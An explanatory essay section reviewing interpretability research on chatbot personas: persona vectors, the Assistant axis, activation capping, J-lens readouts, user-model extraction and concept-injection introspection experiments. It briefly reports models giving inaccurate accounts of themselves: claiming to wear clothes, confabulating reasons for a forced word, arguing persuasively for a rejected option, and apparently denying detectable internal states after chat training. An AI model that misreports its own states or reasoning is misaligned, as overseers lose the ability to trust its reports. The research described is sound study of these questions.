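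The theory is hard to refute. When a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, Marks and colleagues counted this as evidence for the theory, because the model seemed to be drawing on human characters. When a model that is good at mathematics claims that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, they suggest that the network lacks the skill to portray the character properly. Both explanations are reasonable, but together they could account for most of what a chatbot might do.

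Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether anything in the network besides the Assistant has goals. The possibilities range from a network with alien goals that uses the Assistant as a mask to one that runs the character as an operating system would, with no goals of its own. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model would. This counts against a hidden agent that pursues the same goals in every setting.

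Another test suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes as the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a message in which the user was about to announce the result of a coin flip. Heads meant that Claude would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant that it would write a harmful program. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

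### Personality as a direction

A persona vector is a direction in the activations that stands for a character trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, researchers can extract one automatically from nothing more than a description of the trait. For sarcasm, they would collect a set *P* of sarcastic responses and a set *N* of responses without sarcasm, for instance by giving the model opposite instructions and the same questions. The vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets, as in the usual recipe for steering:

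$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

Researchers can steer the model with this vector to make the text more or less sarcastic, or monitor sarcasm by measuring how far the activations already point along the vector. Later researchers extracted two vectors for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions from psychology, one for each end of the scale, and found that they could control several traits at once by combining the vectors.

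A persona vector might capture only a way of talking. If adding the sarcasm vector to the port argument gives "What a surprise, the bridge is closed", the change could be purely stylistic. For the vector to represent a trait, it should also affect what the model does across tasks that share little vocabulary. Vectors from a 2025 study that Marks and colleagues describe partly meet this standard. One affects sycophancy and another the tendency to make things up, and both concern what a model asserts as well as how it sounds. A third vector, for "evil", breaks down into finer features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which could be separate habits that the researchers have grouped under one word.

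Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied whole characters instead of single traits. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role they used five different instructions and the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. They kept the answers in which the model had taken on the role, averaged the activations over those answers, and so obtained a vector for the role. The Assistant axis is the average for the model's ordinary answers minus the average of the *R* role vectors:

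$$a = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r$$

In all three models, this axis is close to the direction along which the roles differ most. Reviewers and consultants are near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts are near the other.

Steering along the axis changes who the model claims to be. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it said Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often made the models write in a mystical, theatrical style.

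The researchers also steered base models along the axis while the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant's end produced more supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant. This supports the claim that post-training builds on characters the network already represents. But the axis measures only how similar a role is to the Assistant. The roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the Assistant, yet a model playing the demon gives more harmful replies.

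### How stable the character is

A personality should stay much the same when the subject changes. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 on each of four kinds of subject. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing. They drifted from it when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed them on whether AI systems are self-aware.

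A user's latest message predicted much of where the model's next reply would fall on the axis (*R*² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but little of how far the model had moved since its previous reply (*R*² of 0.10). The model's position therefore depends mainly on what the user has just written, which makes its personality weakly anchored by human standards. A personality questionnaire could miss this because it doesn't expose the model to an upset user or one who keeps pressing it about its own nature. That may be why the chatbots in Mainz described themselves consistently.

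Lu and colleagues found that they could hold a model near its usual character by setting a minimum τ for the activation's component along the axis. With *v* as the axis, scaled to length one, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the minimum is 5, the rule adds 2 to a component of 3 and leaves a component of 7 unchanged. On prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, the rule cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering the model's scores on tests of ability. The direction therefore affects which requests a model complies with as well as how it writes. The need for an outside correction also shows that training had fixed the character only loosely.

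### Reactions to the user's message

A character with a point of view should react to what it reads. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for such reactions by applying the Jacobian lens to a chat model and its base model as they read the same text. In one example, a user reports taking Tylenol and adds that "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, which is dangerous. At the word "is", the chat model's J-space contained "safe" for the lower dose, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the higher one. For both doses, the base model's J-space contained words such as "pain" and "feels", which fit the user's sentence.

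The researchers saw the same pattern in nine messages that mentioned a death in passing while asking for practical help. In both models, words such as "sorry" and "grief" were prominent during the reply. They were also prominent while the chat model read the message, much more than while the base model read it. Post-training seems to have made the network prepare the Assistant's reaction early, perhaps because it no longer has to predict what the user will write next.

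The network may represent that reaction the same way it represents any character's. The paper cites earlier work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, the Assistant or somebody in a story. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that deleting the J-space's contents made Claude's descriptions flatter and more mechanical, both when it described what it was like to be itself and when it described another person's experience in an imagined scene. These results fit the role-play account well, because on that account describing oneself and describing someone else draw on the same abilities.

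Another J-lens experiment concerns arguments directly. The researchers first asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes where neither choice was agreed to be right, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the opening of its answer so that it appeared to have picked the option it had rejected. Just after this forced choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space. It was much weaker in the base model, and in the chat model when the forced answer was the preferred option or a factual error.

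In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and in most of the rest it stopped. A persuasive argument from a chatbot is therefore poor evidence of which side it would choose if asked. When the forced answer was a factual error, the model argued for it only 3% of the time and usually corrected itself or stopped. "BUT" was strongest in the cases where the model rarely changed course, so it wasn't just a sign of an upcoming change. It is less certain that "BUT" is an objection. It could be a trace of the mismatch between two answers, without a character who objects to it.

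Other readouts look like self-monitoring. When Sonnet 4.5 played a character other than Claude, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared at the start of its turn, although "disclaimer" wasn't in the text. When the researchers told the model not to think about something while copying a sentence, the forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway, and "damn" appeared on 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the base model. "Damn" never appeared when they told either model to think about the concept. The researchers call this a tentative sign that the model registers its failure, but they haven't shown that the failure causes the word. The instruction to suppress a thought might be enough to produce "damn" in any model that predicts text.

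### What a model represents about its reader

A communicative intention requires more than a planned word. On Grice's account, a model that meant the port argument would have to represent what the driver believes, perhaps that the bridge is open, and the effect it seeks, which is to make him expect a delay. Both representations would have to help cause it to write "The bridge is closed". The model would also have to intend the driver to recognise this aim and to believe the claim partly for that reason.

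Most of the research on models' representations of their users concerns simpler facts. In 2024, a team led by Chen trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The best probes for these attributes had accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) predicted the attributes without the model, using only the words and short strings of letters in the user's text, and scored between 0.91 and 0.98. The probes' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether Llama builds up a picture of its user.

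Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to isolate what a model infers about its user and then change it. They used two copies of the same network. One copy, the teacher, read a real conversation. The other, the student, saw only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as their level of education. A small trainable map *A* compressed the teacher's activation into a vector of 128 numbers, and a second map *B* added that vector to the student's activation:

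$$v = A h_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad \tilde h_{\text{student}} = h_{\text{student}} + Bv$$

The researchers trained only *A* and *B*, until the student's answers matched those the original model gave after reading the conversation. The student never saw the conversation, so its information about the user could come only from *v*. The training target was the original model's guess about the user, which might be wrong.

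They changed a guess by shifting *v* from the average for one answer towards the average for another. In Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of the model's answers about the user, compared with 21% for steering the full activation and 13% for a random vector. An edit could also change what the model wrote. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income made its travel suggestions cheaper. These effects are better evidence of a user model than a probe gives. But the edits also flipped 37% of answers about attributes they weren't meant to change, so the model's representation of the user doesn't separate cleanly into individual attributes.

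A probe can also easily learn the wrong thing. Holmov and colleagues trained one on prompts that stated an attribute outright, and it scored 0.99 on other prompts of that kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where the model had to infer the attribute.

Representing a user's income or education falls far short of what Grice's account requires. The model can't learn from the driver's age whether he knows about the bridge. The Tylenol example comes a little closer, because "WARNING" suggests an action to take for the user. But the lens shows only that word, and the model might represent the danger without representing that the user is unaware of it.

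A researcher could test whether a model represents what its reader knows by having it write an argument for each of two drivers, one who has just seen that a bridge is closed and one who hasn't. Suppose the model explains the closure only to the second driver. She could then swap the model's representations of what the drivers know, without changing the text. If the model now explained the closure to the driver who had already seen it, a representation of the reader's knowledge would be helping to determine which premises the model includes. She would still have to show that the model represents the belief its argument is meant to produce.

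### Naming a planted concept

A reader can also ask a model what it meant, but the answer is useful only if it depends on the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for this dependence by inserting a state himself. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he might have injected a thought, added the vector to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

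At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials. It made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported the injection before it had written the concept's name, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. Injecting the same vectors didn't make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions. But the model also described how the thought felt, and nothing in the experiment supports those details.

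*Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated the main result in an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed the first part of the conversation, then measured how well the model's output probabilities distinguished nine concepts. The best result was 1.66 bits, out of a maximum of log<sub>2</sub> 9, or about 3.17 bits, for nine equally likely concepts.

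Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often detect an injected concept without being able to identify it. The models then tended to guess something common and concrete, such as "apple". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a reason for this. In Gemma3-27B, some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress other features that would make the model answer "No" when asked whether it detects an injection. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

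The Gemma base model lacked this ability and reported a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse answers. This ability and the J-space reactions therefore both depend on post-training. Gemma did best when it answered as the Assistant. When the researchers had it write a story about an AI reporting on its internal state, it tended to make things up. Removing the direction for refusal raised detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from zero to 7%. This suggests that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts even when they could detect a planted one.

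Whether the model can name an injected concept also depends on which part of the representation researchers inject. Sonnet 4.5 named the concept on most trials when they injected J-lens vectors. The part of a concept's ordinary vector that lies in the J-space worked nearly as well, though it held only 6 to 7% of the variance. The rest of the vector produced few reports, even at several times the strength. If the model's reports draw on so little of its activity, it could honestly report what it meant and still leave out most of what determined its words.

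### When a word counts as intended

One of Lindsey's experiments comes close to testing intention. He asked Opus 4.1 for the first word that came to mind on reading a sentence unrelated to bread, but forced it to answer "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, it said the word was an accident. He then repeated the test with the "bread" vector injected while the model was reading the sentence, and it often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it.

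Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the forced answer. The model's answer about whether it meant a word therefore seems to depend on what its earlier activations had made it likely to say. But those activations need not be an intention in Grice's sense, because they could make "bread" likely without representing a reader or any effect on the reader. The model's answer also relied on a false record, which the injection had created.

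Like other readers, researchers who name these states from lists of words tend to imagine a person who might say "BUT" or "damn", much as people saw fighting and chasing in Heider and Simmel's moving shapes. One safeguard is to have people label the readouts without knowing which model or instruction produced them. Another is to use the label to make a prediction that a plainer description wouldn't support. If "BUT" is an objection, strengthening that state should make the model raise reasons against the option it was forced to choose, not just write "but" more often.
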